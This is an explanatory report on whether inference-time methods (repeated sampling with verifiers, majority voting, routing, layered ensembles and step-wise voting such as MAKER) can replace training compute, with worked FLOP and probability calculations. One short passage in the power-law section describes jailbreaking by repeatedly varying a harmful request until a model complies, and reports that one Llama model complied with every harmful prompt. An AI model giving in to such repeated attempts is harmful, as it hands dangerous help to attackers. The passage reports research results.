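# Ensembles, routers and mixture-of-agents as substitutes for training compute

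## Training compute, inference compute and the claim that one can replace the other

A large language model is a program that continues text. A developer can get better results by training a bigger model on more data, which takes a great deal of computation once, before anyone uses the model. The developer can also leave the model unchanged and use more computation to answer each question, by letting the model reason for longer, collecting many answers and picking one, or putting several models to work on the same problem. How far this second use of computation can replace the first matters to companies, which pay for both, and to governments, whose rules mostly count only training.

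### What it costs to train a model and to run it

A model consists of parameters, also called weights, which are numbers that determine how it turns input into output. There are usually billions of them. The model's input and output are text split into tokens, pieces about the length of a short word. During training, software feeds the model a stretch of text, compares its prediction for each next token with the actual one, and adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After training, the parameters stay fixed. Inference means running the trained model. It produces one token, which is added to the input, and repeats this until the answer is complete.

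Researchers count both costs in FLOP, floating-point operations, each of them a single addition or multiplication. The usual approximations go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). For a model with N parameters and D training tokens:

- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token

The factor of 2 comes from the one multiplication and one addition that involve each parameter for every token, as the technical report *CWM* (2025) derives. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each parameter contributed to the error. This takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass because it computes gradients for both the weights and the inputs, so training takes about 2 + 4 = 6 operations per parameter per token. *ScAn-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for methods of studying how models scale, still uses the factor of 6.

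DeepMind's Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters. At about 20 training tokens per parameter, roughly the most efficient ratio for training, D is 1.4 trillion. Training then takes 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP. Running the model takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, so an answer of 1,000 tokens takes 1.4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP. The compute used for training could generate 4.2 billion such answers. Even a thousand attempts at one question would use less than a millionth of that compute.

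That gap makes the substitution tempting, but the developer trains the model once and runs it for every question. Dividing training compute (6ND) by inference compute per token (2N) gives 3D, so a model of any size has used as much compute in service as in training once it has processed three times as many tokens as it trained on. For Chinchilla, that is 4.2 trillion tokens. At a thousand attempts per question and 1,000 tokens per attempt, it would reach that total after 4.2 million questions, which is not many for a popular product.

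A model a tenth of the size, with 7 billion parameters and the same ratio of tokens to parameters, takes a hundredth as much compute to train, because both N and D are ten times smaller. It takes a tenth as much compute to produce each token, so ten of its answers use as much inference compute as one answer from the large model. The case for ensembles of small models rests largely on the fact that training compute falls faster than inference compute as models shrink.

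The claim that inference compute can replace training compute is weaker than it looks, because developers now train small models on far more data than the Chinchilla ratio suggests. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) puts the training data of the Llama 3 family at 15 trillion tokens. Training an 8-billion-parameter model on that much text takes about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, more than Chinchilla took, so a model with few parameters can still have used a lot of training compute. Developers have a commercial reason to train this way. The paper estimates that a developer who wants the quality of a 13-billion-parameter model and expects to serve 2 trillion tokens can cut total compute by 17% by training a 7-billion-parameter model for longer. This replaces inference compute with training compute, the reverse of using an ensemble to save training compute.

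Both formulas are approximations, and the one for inference, 2N per token, can underestimate compute because it omits the computation that grows with context length. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* drops this term because it is relatively small when the context is well under twelve times the model's internal width. For a width of 8,192, twelve times the width is about 98,000 tokens, and a long chain of reasoning, or an ensemble that passes many drafts between models, can come close to that. Some newer designs also send each token through the same layers more than once. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, points out that this adds computation before each token appears, so 2N would undercount that too.

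Training compute became the standard measure of capability because it predicts a model's quality fairly well. Researchers fit formulas called scaling laws to many training runs, more than 400 in Chinchilla's case. These formulas predict a model's loss (its average error in predicting text) from its number of parameters and training tokens, which also determine its training compute. Lower loss goes with better performance on tasks. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models of 150 million to 6 billion parameters and found that loss closely tracked the average score on a wide range of tests. Training compute is also practical for regulators because it is a single figure that developers can calculate before a run begins, and using it doesn't require agreement on a test for dangerous abilities. So legislators wrote FLOP figures into statutes, which a later section examines. These figures exclude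 the computation users do with a model after training.

### Ways of spending inference compute

The example for all the methods is the question of which two whole numbers, both larger than 1, multiply to 8,051. The answer, 83 and 97, takes some work to find but only one multiplication to check.

The simplest method is longer reasoning. A model asked to factor 8,051 may give 87 and 93 if it answers at once, but these multiply to 8,091. If it first writes out intermediate steps, which is called chain of thought, it may work out that 8,051 is 8,100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which factors into (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). This still uses one model and one attempt, but it generates more tokens, each taking 2N FLOPs.

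Repeated sampling works because models normally choose their tokens with some randomness, so asking the same question fifty times produces different answers. A verifier, which can be a unit test, a proof checker or another model, then checks them. Here it is a short program that multiplies each pair and keeps one that gives 8,051. If the verifier gives scores, keeping the highest-scoring of n answers is called best-of-n. Only one of the answers needs to be right. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. A model that is right only 5% of the time has a 92% chance of producing at least one right answer in fifty attempts. Coverage, or pass@k, is the share of problems for which at least one of k answers is correct. Higher coverage improves performance only if the verifier can identify the right answer, and few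 questions are as easy to check as this one.

Majority voting picks the most common answer and needs no verifier. If four of ten answers are the correct 83 and 97, three are 87 and 93, and the rest differ from one another, the vote is right. But if the model tends to give 87 and 93 more often than any other answer, more samples only make the wrong result more certain. Voting works only when the right answer is the most common one, while a good verifier can pick it out even if it appears just once.

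With routing, only one model answers each question. A router, which is a program or a small model, classifies the question, for example as arithmetic, and sends it to the component model that does best on that type. This takes the compute for one answer plus a small amount for the router. OpenAI presented GPT-5 as one system, but it contained a fast model for most questions, a slower reasoning model for hard ones, and a router that chose between them based on the request's complexity, the tools it needed and the user's stated wishes.

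In a layered ensemble, of which Mixture-of-Agents is the best-known design, models improve on each other's drafts. Three models might first answer the question separately, producing one draft with 83 and 97, another with 87 and 93, and a third that only places the numbers on either side of 90. In the next layer, three models receive the question and all three drafts, and each writes an improved answer. A last model merges those into one. This produces seven answers but takes more than seven times the compute of one, because reading a draft also takes 2N FLOPs per token. With answers of 1,000 tokens and models of equal size, the ensemble processes about 19,000 tokens, compared with 1,000 for a single model.

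Orchestration divides the task instead of repeating it. One of the two factors must be smaller than 90, so an orchestrator could have one model try divisors up to 45, another try 46 to 89, and a third write a program as a cross-check, then combine the results. In a guide for builders, OpenAI describes the same pattern for its own models, with a primary agent delegating parts of a task to subagents that work in parallel and return their output for a final synthesis.

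Sampling with a verifier, voting and routing all return an answer that some component model wrote, so they can solve a problem only if at least one attempt solved it. Layered ensembles and orchestrators write new text from partial results, so they can in principle solve a problem that no component solved alone. They can also make a correct draft wrong by rewriting it.

Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, lists chain of thought and repeated sampling with verification among the techniques that achieve the same performance with less training compute but more inference compute. It says these trade-offs typically span only a few orders of magnitude.

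### What does not count as an ensemble here

A mixture of experts is one model, although its name suggests several. Its layers contain many sub-networks, and a small gate sends each token to a few of them. Developers train the gate and the sub-networks together, and no sub-network could answer a question by itself. Only the parameters that are active for a given token count in the compute formulas, so the model can be very large on disk and still need fairly little compute to run.

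Merging combines the weights of two or more models, for instance by averaging them. Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a more capable one. Both produce a single model with new weights, which takes as much compute to run as any other model of its size. Epoch AI lists distillation as a technique that raises training compute to save on inference, whereas an ensemble does the reverse. Distillation can give a small model some of a large model's ability, which is another reason parameter count is a poor guide to the computation behind a model.

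### Two claims that are easy to confuse

People who argue that ensembles can replace training compute tend to have one of two things in mind:

- An ensemble beats its best member.
- An ensemble of small models matches a frontier model, that is, one of the most capable single models of its day.

In a hypothetical example, three small models solve 40, 45 and 50 percent of a test, their combination solves 56 percent, and a frontier model solves 85 percent. The ensemble beats its best member but remains 29 points below the frontier model. If three frontier models that each score 85 percent reached 89 percent together, the gain would be real and perhaps valuable, but each model would already have needed a frontier training run. To show that inference compute can replace training compute on the scale that matters to a law or a treaty, a combination of small models would have to match a much larger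 model.

Even the claim that an ensemble beats its best member needs a comparison at equal inference compute. Comparing the ensemble with one attempt by that member mixes the benefit of combining models with the benefit of using more compute. The layered ensemble described above processed nineteen times as many tokens as a single answer. If its best member used that many tokens on repeated attempts and a vote, the advantage of having several models might shrink or vanish.

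### Parallel attempts inside commercial models

The frontier model in such a comparison may also make more than one attempt at an answer. Deep Think, a mode Google sells for its Gemini models, generates many ideas at once, considers them in parallel, and can revise or combine them before answering, according to Google's *Try Deep Think in the Gemini app* (2025). Google also used reinforcement learning, or training by reward, to teach the model to make use of the extra reasoning. One version took hours over hard problems and reached the gold-medal standard at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. The faster variant that Google released reached bronze level on the company's own evaluation. Because the two are variants and not the same model at two settings, the gap gives only a rough idea of how much the longer reasoning helped. Doshi (2025), in *Gemini 3 Deep Think is now available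 in the Gemini app*, credits "advanced parallel reasoning" for the next version's 45.1% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract puzzles.

OpenAI describes gpt-5-thinking-pro as gpt-5-thinking with a setting that uses parallel compute when answering a request. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) likewise calls GPT-5.5 Pro "the same underlying model" in such a setting. The Pro and ordinary versions therefore have the same training compute. OpenAI still ran some safety evaluations on Pro separately, because it judged that the setting could materially change the risks. OpenAI discloses less about later models. Its developer guide, *Using GPT-5.6*, says only that pro mode applies "more model work" before it returns one final answer and that the customer pays for all the tokens. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of its September 2026 flagship, mentions a Pro version but doesn't describe how it works.

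OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026) introduces "ultra", a setting that runs four agents in parallel by default, and compares it with a single agent using the same model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The score rose from 88.8% to 91.9% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line tasks), from 90.4% to 92.2% on BrowseComp (web research) and from 71.2% to 74.3% on SEC-Bench Pro (demonstrating security flaws in software). These are the developer's own figures, and the first two tests leave little room above the baseline. The move from GPT-5.5 to GPT-5.6 Sol had brought larger gains, from 84.4% to 90.4% on BrowseComp and from 45.8% to 71.2% on SEC-Bench Pro. Still, the 92.2% that four agents reached on BrowseComp in July is slightly above the 91.5% that OpenAI reported for GPT-6 Astra in September. Which of two models looks stronger can therefore depend on the setting, so a comparison between an ensemble and a frontier model should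 take into account how many attempts the frontier model's score is based on.

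## Repeated sampling: weaker models given hundreds of attempts

The simplest way to get a stronger model's results out of a weaker one is to let it attempt each problem many times. *Large Language Monkeys* (Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, 2024) tested how much this helps by giving models up to 10,000 attempts at each problem. Those models are long out of date, but later arguments about repeated sampling start from the paper's results.

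### From one attempt to 250

Brown and colleagues used five sets of problems. They took 128 grade-school word problems from GSM8K and 128 harder problems from MATH. MiniF2F supplied 130 theorems to prove in Lean, a formal language whose checker accepts a proof only if every step follows. CodeContests supplied 140 programming competition problems with test cases. Two versions of Meta's Llama 3, with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters, made 10,000 attempts at every problem in these four sets. The prompt stayed essentially the same and each attempt was independent of the others, so the answers differed mainly by chance.

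The fifth set, SWE-bench Lite, comes closest to paid work. It consists of 300 real issues from open-source software projects. The model edits the project's code, and unit tests decide whether the edit resolves the issue. Each attempt is a whole session of searching and editing files, so Brown and colleagues stopped at 250 per issue. The open model DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct solved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt each. With 250, at least one attempt succeeded on 56%. The best single-attempt system of the time, which combined GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, solved 43%.

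Some very small models gained even more in proportion. Google's Gemma-2B went from 0.02% to 7.1% on CodeContests, and Pythia-160M went from 0.27% to 57% on MATH. Some of Pythia's 57% probably came from guessing, because the grading checks only the final answer, which in MATH is often a small whole number. Brown and colleagues read 105 chains of reasoning behind correct GSM8K answers from the 8-billion-parameter Llama and found over 90% of them sound, but they report no such check for Pythia. On CodeContests, where a lucky guess is much less likely, every Pythia model scored zero after 10,000 attempts.

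Five attempts per issue with DeepSeek solved 29.6% of SWE-bench Lite for $10.80 in total. With the same software around the model, one attempt per issue by Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 26.7% for $51, and one by GPT-4o solved 24% for $39. But at DeepSeek's price per attempt, the 250 attempts per issue that solved 56% would cost about $540, roughly ten times the bill for Claude. Brown and colleagues didn't give Claude or GPT-4o 250 attempts, so the headline result compares many attempts by a weaker model with one attempt by a stronger model.

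Their comparison of the two Llamas is fairer because it holds inference compute equal. The smaller model can write about nine answers with the compute the larger one uses for one. At every compute budget they examined, the smaller model had higher coverage on GSM8K, MATH and MiniF2F, while the larger model almost always did better on CodeContests. If both were trained on the 15 trillion tokens that Sardana and colleagues give for the Llama 3 family, the smaller one took about a ninth of the training compute. On three of the four tests, then, extra attempts more than made up for that difference, at least as measured by coverage.

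### Why coverage rises slowly and regularly

If a model solves a problem with probability p per attempt, its coverage on that problem after k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With p = 1%, coverage is 10% after ten attempts, 63% after a hundred and 99.3% after five hundred.

The measured curves look quite different. Coverage of a whole test often climbs steadily over four orders of magnitude of attempts, close to a straight line when k, the number of attempts, is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Brown and colleagues fitted it with c ≈ exp(akᵇ), where c is coverage and a and b are negative constants for each model and test. The fit is looser than for the scaling laws for training, and on MiniF2F it is poor.

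The regularity comes from averaging over problems of different difficulty. Take a hypothetical test with equal numbers of problems at four levels of p:

| Attempts | p = 10% | p = 1% | p = 0.1% | p = 0.01% | Whole test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% | 2.8% |
| 10 | 65% | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 19% |
| 100 | 100% | 63% | 10% | 1% | 43% |
| 1,000 | 100% | 100% | 63% | 10% | 68% |
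| 10,000 | 100% | 100% | 100% | 63% | 91% |

The share of problems solved makes the same quick jump at every level, but with each step down in p, the jump takes ten times as many attempts. After k attempts, the model has solved nearly all the problems with p well above 1/k and hardly any with p well below it. Each tenfold increase in attempts therefore lets the model solve roughly one more level, and after the first ten attempts, it raises the overall score by 23 to 25 points.

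Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) turned this into a theorem in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* They track −log(coverage), which is close to the share of problems left unsolved when that share is small. For a single problem, it falls exponentially with k. For the whole test, it falls as a power law, in proportion to k⁻ᵇ (here with b positive), if the density of problems near p = 0 is proportional to pᵇ⁻¹. Under mild assumptions the converse also holds, so a power law in the results implies this distribution of very hard problems. For example, if the values of p are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average failure rate is the integral of (1 − p)ᵏ over that range, which is 1/(k + 1). So b = 1, and ten times the attempts leave about a tenth as many problems unsolved. When hard problems are more common, b is smaller. At b = 0.3, ten times the attempts only halve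 the unsolved share.

Schaeffer and colleagues found the predicted pattern in the Pythia results on MATH and in data on jailbreaking, where an attacker keeps varying a harmful request until a model complies. One Llama model's curve didn't follow a power law, but this also fits the prediction, because the model complied with every harmful prompt within the allowed number of attempts, so there was no tail of very hard cases.

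So the smooth curve describes the mix of problems in a test, for a given model, as much as it describes a general return on inference compute. It continues only as long as there are harder problems on which p is tiny but above zero, and no finite experiment can tell a tiny p from zero. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) uses 2,048 attempts per problem on a 2026 mathematics contest to find out what a model can still solve after developers remove some of its parameters. It likewise cautions that a success that never turned up may be rare rather than impossible.

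### The ceiling set by an imperfect verifier

A user still has to identify a correct answer among the samples. On MATH, coverage for the 8-billion-parameter Llama rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Brown and colleagues then chose answers without looking at the solutions, using majority voting, best-of-n with a reward model (a model trained to score answers), and a vote weighted by those scores. Over the same range, the largest improvement from any of these methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. Unlike voting, best-of-n could in principle select a correct answer that appears only rarely, but more samples also include more wrong answers, and the method fails if the reward model scores any of them above the correct one.

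Software looks like a better case because tests can reject bad code. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) examined what happens when the tests let some bad code through. They used HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short Python exercises for which other researchers had written much more thorough tests. The ordinary tests served as the verifier, and the thorough ones showed which accepted programs worked. For example, one exercise asks for the positive numbers in a list. A model's program also cut every decimal down to a whole number, but it passed because the ordinary tests contained only whole numbers.

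Weaker models produced such false positives more often than stronger ones. Drawing more samples doesn't change the share of accepted programs that are correct. If a weak model's share is below a strong model's accuracy on a single attempt, the weak model can't catch up, however many samples it draws. Several of the models that Stroebl and colleagues tested were in this position relative to GPT-4o.

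Their figures for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval allow a worked example. Easy tasks make up 58% of the total, and the model gets 87% of attempts at them right. On the hard tasks, the other 42%, it gets 13% right. The tests accept every right program and also 25% of the wrong ones. An attempt at a hard task then ends in one of three ways:

- The program is right and passes: 13%.
- The program is wrong and passes: 87% × 25% = 21.75%.
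- The program is wrong and fails, so the model tries again: 65.25%.

Each attempt has the same odds as the last, so on the harder tasks the program that finally passes is right with probability 13 / (13 + 21.75), or 37.4%, however many attempts the model makes. On easy tasks the same calculation gives 96.4%. Averaged over all tasks, accuracy is 55.9% with one attempt and 69.8% with five, and it can never exceed 71.6%, even though coverage keeps rising towards 100%. More attempts therefore can't make the weaker model as accurate as a stronger one that is right 75% of the time on its first attempt.

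More attempts can even make the result worse. Suppose a right program scores 1, an accepted wrong program scores −1, and giving up scores 0. The total per hundred tasks is then 44.9 with one attempt, 47.2 with two and 46.1 with three. With unlimited attempts it falls to 43.2, below the total for one attempt, because the later attempts go mostly to hard tasks, where an accepted program is more likely to be wrong. In experiments by Stroebl and colleagues, when an accepted bug was weighted four times as heavily as a working program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they plotted.

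The exercises are small, the models date from 2024, and a minority of tasks with especially poor tests accounts for much of the effect. But the set-up is also generous, because a programmer with a new problem rarely has good human-written tests. Weak tests could also inflate the 56% on SWE-bench Lite. Brown and colleagues used the benchmark's own tests both to select the successful attempt and to score it, so a wrong edit that passed those tests would count as a success. They checked for unreliable tests and found 34 issues where the same edit could pass on one run and fail on the next. Leaving those out barely changed the results, but that check can't reveal a test that consistently accepts a wrong edit.

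### Better verifiers raise the ceiling

The ceiling depends heavily on the verifier. In the worked example, if the share of wrong programs that pass falls from 25% to 5%, the ceiling rises from 71.6% to 89.0%. If the share falls to 1%, the ceiling rises to 97.3%. Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, tried to build a good verifier from many mediocre ones. Their system, Weaver, combines 33 openly available reward models and judge models of 7 to 72 billion parameters.

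A plain average of the scores works badly because some of these verifiers are much better than others. The best should get more weight, but identifying them would normally require thousands of answers that people have marked. Weaver instead estimates each verifier's accuracy from how often the verifiers agree. Suppose that half of the answers are right and that two verifiers, with accuracies x and y, make their mistakes independently. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, which has probability xy + (1 − x)(1 − y). Two verifiers with 90% accuracy therefore agree 82% of the time, and two with 60% accuracy agree 52% of the time. With three or more verifiers, the rates of agreement between pairs are enough to calculate each one's accuracy, provided they do better than chance. Bayes' rule then gives the weights. A "correct" from the 90% verifier multiplies the odds that an answer is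 right by 9, and one from the 60% verifier multiplies them by 1.5. The full method lets a verifier's accuracy differ between right and wrong answers, discards the worst verifiers, and uses marked answers for only about 1% of the questions.

Saad-Falcon and colleagues had Llama 3.3 70B write 100 answers to each question in four sets of mathematics, science and general-knowledge questions. The average scores were:

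| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, first answer | 68.4% |
| Plain average of the ten top-ranked reward models | 69.1% |
| Majority voting over 100 answers | 72.2% |
| OpenAI's o3-mini, one answer | 86.7% |
| Weaver over 100 answers | 87.7% |
| Coverage of the 100 answers | 91.9% |

This is good evidence against the claim that imperfect verifiers make repeated sampling useless. An older model without special training in reasoning matched a reasoning model, and the selection method achieved most of the accuracy that coverage allowed. The evidence for small models is weaker. When models of about 8 billion parameters or fewer both generated and verified the answers, Weaver reached 70.0% accuracy, compared with 57.2% for majority voting. That is close to the 71.6% that the 70-billion-parameter Llama reached with majority voting, but almost 17 points below o3-mini. Weaver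 also works less well where correct answers are rare, as in competition mathematics. The verifiers tend to make the same mistakes on hard questions, which violates the assumption that their errors are independent and makes each additional verifier less useful.

The inference compute is also large. Saad-Falcon and colleagues put the compute for checking 100 answers to one question at 35 × 10¹⁸ FLOP. Training the 70-billion-parameter model that writes the answers on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so checking answers to some 180,000 questions would use as much compute as training the model. To reduce this, they trained a 400-million-parameter verifier to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept about 98% of Weaver's accuracy and, by their count, cut verification compute by 99.97%. However, they trained and tested it on questions from the same set, so a different kind of task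 would probably need its own small verifier.

Formal proof avoids the problem because Lean doesn't accept a wrong proof of a stated theorem, so higher coverage means higher performance. Mistral AI, a French developer, designed its open model Leanstral for many parallel attempts, with "Lean as a perfect verifier". Mistral AI's benchmark, FLTEval, consists of contributions to a project that is writing out the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean. By Mistral AI's own figures, Leanstral scored 26.3 with two attempts for $36, while Claude Sonnet scored 2.6 points less for $549. With sixteen attempts, Leanstral reached 31.9, still behind Claude Opus 4.6, which cost $1,650.

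The next version, Leanstral 1.5, overtook Opus 4.6. It scored 43.2 with eight attempts, while Opus scored 39.6 at about seven times the cost, as the technology site i-SCOOP reported. The new model has 119 billion parameters but uses only 6.5 billion for each token, according to Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5 119B A6B*, which helps to keep each attempt cheap. Better training mattered at least as much as the number of attempts. With a single attempt, the new version scored 28.9, up from 21.9 for the old one, which is most of the improvement the old version got from using sixteen attempts instead of one. Proof writing in Lean is about the most favourable setting for repeated sampling. Few fields have a checker like Lean, and even Lean can't check whether a definition captures the concept the mathematician had in mind, which is part of the work in FLTEval.

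### Repeated sampling with newer open models

Recent work on software agents uses far fewer attempts and puts more effort into choosing among them. *SWE-World* (2026) reports a 32-billion-parameter agent that solves 55.0% of SWE-bench Verified, a human-screened set of issues like those in SWE-bench Lite. The score rises to 68.2% when the agent makes eight attempts and a verifier, trained to predict test results without running the tests, chooses among them. Two older verifiers reached 59.4% and 59.6% with the same agent, so the difference of about nine points came from the choice of verifier. One of the older verifiers stopped improving after about five attempts.

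The weakest models don't seem to benefit the most. In *SWE-TRACE* (2026), extra inference compute, guided by learned scores, raised a 30-billion-parameter model's score on the same benchmark from 63.5% to 71.2%, but a 4-billion-parameter model's only from 38.9% to 40.7%. The pattern was similar on problems from the 2025 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students. *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models* (2025) covers four open models with up to 5,000 attempts at each part of a problem and no limit on submissions. Only gpt-oss-120b, which also scored highest of the four, had the potential to reach a gold medal. The ranking of the other three changed with the number of attempts. Qwen3-235B beat the much smaller gpt-oss-20b when attempts were few but gained less from additional ones, so a model's score on one attempt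 doesn't reliably predict its score on thousands.

*SWE-Replay* (2026) describes a way to make repeated attempts cheaper by restarting from selected steps of earlier ones, which cut costs by up to 17.4% on SWE-bench Verified. That saving is useful, but small compared with the cost of running eight or 250 times as many attempts.

The gap that Brown and colleagues found persists where no good verifier exists. *ScaleDiag* (2026) studies models that must find the right point to click on a screen. Eight samples raised coverage by 5.1 to 11.0 points over a single deterministic answer, depending on the model, but picking the most central of the eight points changed accuracy by only −1.4 to +0.3 points. When the single answer was wrong but the samples included the right location, that location often appeared only once or twice among the eight.

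The models that weaker ones would have to match have improved a great deal. The top entry on one public leaderboard for SWE-bench Verified had reached 97% by September 2026, according to *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), about 26 points above the better of the two open agents described here. The exact gap is unreliable because the benchmark is an imperfect verifier, and OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it in February 2026 after an audit found faults in its tests. On Terminal-Bench 2.1, some open models have caught up without hundreds of attempts. Their developers report 90.6% for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash and 88.3% for Kimi K3, compared with 89.1% for Claude Opus 5 and 88.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These results are weak evidence about small models, since the largest open ones now have up to 2.4 trillion parameters. Vendors have also moved away from letting users control how their models sample, so many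 independent attempts are easier to run on open models.

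## Voting: a million-step puzzle solved by a small model

Most later work on majority voting builds on self-consistency, which Wang, Wei and colleagues introduced in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022). They had a model write 40 chains of reasoning for each question and took a majority vote on the final answers alone. One question describes a 60-mile bike trip with one stop after 20 miles and another 15 miles before the end, and asks how far apart the stops are. The model's default answer was 40 miles, which ignores the last 15. Two sampled chains reached the right answer, 25, by different routes. Wang and colleagues expected correct chains to agree more often than mistaken ones.

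On the grade-school math problems of GSM8K, voting raised the score of PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion parameters, from 56.5% to 74.4%. Five or ten samples usually produced most of the gain. Weighting each vote by the probability the model assigned to its chain of reasoning didn't help, because those probabilities were about the same for right and wrong chains. Voting improved every model on this test, but smaller models gained less and didn't catch up with much larger ones. UL2, with 20 billion parameters, went from 4.1% to 7.3%, and LaMDA, with 137 billion, went from 17.1% to 27.7%, about half of PaLM's score with a single answer.

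### A puzzle cut into single moves

In self-consistency, the vote comes once, after a complete chain of reasoning. A long task can go wrong before then, so Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, held a vote on every step instead. They tested this on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks of different sizes. The player must move the whole stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With D disks, the shortest solution takes 2ᴰ − 1 moves, which is 1,023 for ten disks and 1,048,575 for twenty.

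Researchers at Apple had already used the puzzle on reasoning models, which had to write out the whole solution in one answer. Those models failed completely beyond about eight disks, or 255 moves, according to Cognizant's *Shattering the Illusion* (2025), a post from the technology company whose AI laboratory worked on the new system with the University of Texas at Austin. That system, MAKER, solved the puzzle with twenty disks without one wrong move. It handles each move in the same way:

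1. Software sends the model the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks.
2. The model replies with the next move and the position that results from it.
3. The software discards the reply if it is too long or breaks the required format.
4. The software keeps asking until one answer has k more votes than any other. Two votes count as the same answer only if both the move and the resulting position match exactly.
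5. The winning position goes into the prompt for the next move.

No call contains the history of the game, so the prompt is as short at move 900,000 as at the start. But this design requires the model to write out the new position as well as the move, which gives it more chances to make a mistake.

### Why a lead of three or four votes is enough

Suppose the model gives the right answer with probability p and otherwise always gives the same wrong one. This is an unfavourable case, since wrong votes that split among several answers are easier to beat. Take any sequence of votes in which the right answer wins. It contains k more right votes than wrong ones. Turning every right vote into a wrong one and every wrong vote into a right one produces a sequence in which the wrong answer wins. The original sequence is more probable than its mirror image by a factor of (p/(1 − p))ᵏ, however long the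 race lasted. Every winning sequence has such a mirror image, so the odds on the right answer are (p/(1 − p))ᵏ to 1. That gives

- chance that one step is right = 1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)ᵏ)
- chance that all s steps are right = the same expression to the power s

With p = 0.99, the odds of a correct step are 99ᵏ to 1. A lead of three votes gives odds of 970,299 to 1. Over 1,048,575 steps, that means 1.08 errors on average and about a 34% chance of no errors. With a lead of four, the odds are 96 million to 1 and the task succeeds 99% of the time. Without voting, the chance of success is 0.99 to the power 1,048,575, which has more than 4,500 zeros between the decimal point and the first nonzero digit.

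Raising the required lead from three votes to four takes about a third more calls and turns a task that usually fails into one that almost always succeeds. A race to a lead of k takes about k/(2p − 1) votes on average, which is 3.06 for a lead of three and 4.08 for a lead of four.

The same arithmetic determines how the number of calls grows with the length of the task. At p = 0.99, each extra vote in the required lead makes errors 99 times rarer, so it allows a task 99 times longer at the same overall reliability. To succeed 95% of the time, the winning answer at each step needs a lead of three votes for a thousand steps, four for a million and six for a billion. The required lead k grows with the logarithm of the number of steps s, so the total number of calls grows in proportion to s × ln s. The calls for a single step can run in parallel, so the time grows only in proportion to s.

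The method depends on giving each call just one step. If each step is right with probability p, a call that has to produce m steps gets them all right with probability pᵐ. At p = 0.99, a call for 1,000 steps is entirely right about once in 23,000 attempts, and the software would need several such successes to declare a winner. Meyerson and colleagues show that the cost rises exponentially with m. This favors voting on small pieces of a task over the more common practice of having several models finish the whole task and then comparing the results.

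### Choosing the model and the cost

Meyerson and colleagues first measured how often different models got a random sample of single steps wrong. From that they calculated the lead each model would need for a 95% chance of completing the puzzle, and what the run would cost at October 2025 prices. Some of the results were:

| Model | Wrong steps | Lead needed | Projected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.58% | 6 | $1,700 |
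| gpt-4.1-mini | 0.22% | 3 | $3,500 |
| o3-mini | 0.18% | 3 | $9,400 |
| Kimi K2 | 3.93% | 6 | $22,900 |
| gpt-4.1-nano | 35.71% | 29 | $41,900 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18.39% | 12 | $71,200 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 100% | none is enough | – |

The open model gpt-oss-20B was the cheapest, but the researchers ran the full puzzle on gpt-4.1-mini because OpenAI's service handled millions of calls more reliably. Size was a poor guide to accuracy. Kimi K2, with a trillion parameters, made slightly more mistakes per step than gpt-oss-20B, with 20 billion. The reasoning model o3-mini was barely more accurate than gpt-4.1-mini and would have cost nearly three times as much. gpt-4.1-nano had a lower price per token than gpt-4.1-mini, but it needed so many votes that the run would have cost twelve times as much. Llama 3.2 3B got every sampled step wrong, so voting could not help it.

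So a model needs enough training to get a step right more often than wrong, and voting can then provide the remaining accuracy. To complete the puzzle 95% of the time without voting, a model could make at most about one mistake in 20 million steps. That error rate is about 45,000 times lower than gpt-4.1-mini's, and no model in the comparison came close to it. Voting achieved the required accuracy with roughly three times the inference compute.

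The total compute is also modest. If gpt-oss-20B used all of its 20 billion parameters for every token, writing all its answers for the full puzzle would take about 3 × 10²⁰ FLOP by the 2N formula, a two-thousandth of the compute used to train Chinchilla. This figure excludes the compute for reading the prompts and is for a run that Meyerson and colleagues projected but didn't carry out. The model they did use counts as small because it is cheap. OpenAI hasn't published its parameter count or training compute, so we can't calculate from the successful run exactly how much inference compute substitutes for a given amount of training compute.

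### Discarding suspicious replies

The derivation assumes that each vote is an independent draw with the same chance of being right. One reason to discard replies is to make that assumption hold. In the full run, the software rejected any reply longer than 750 tokens. It also applied a very weak verifier, rejecting any reply that broke the format or whose position didn't contain each of the twenty disks exactly once.

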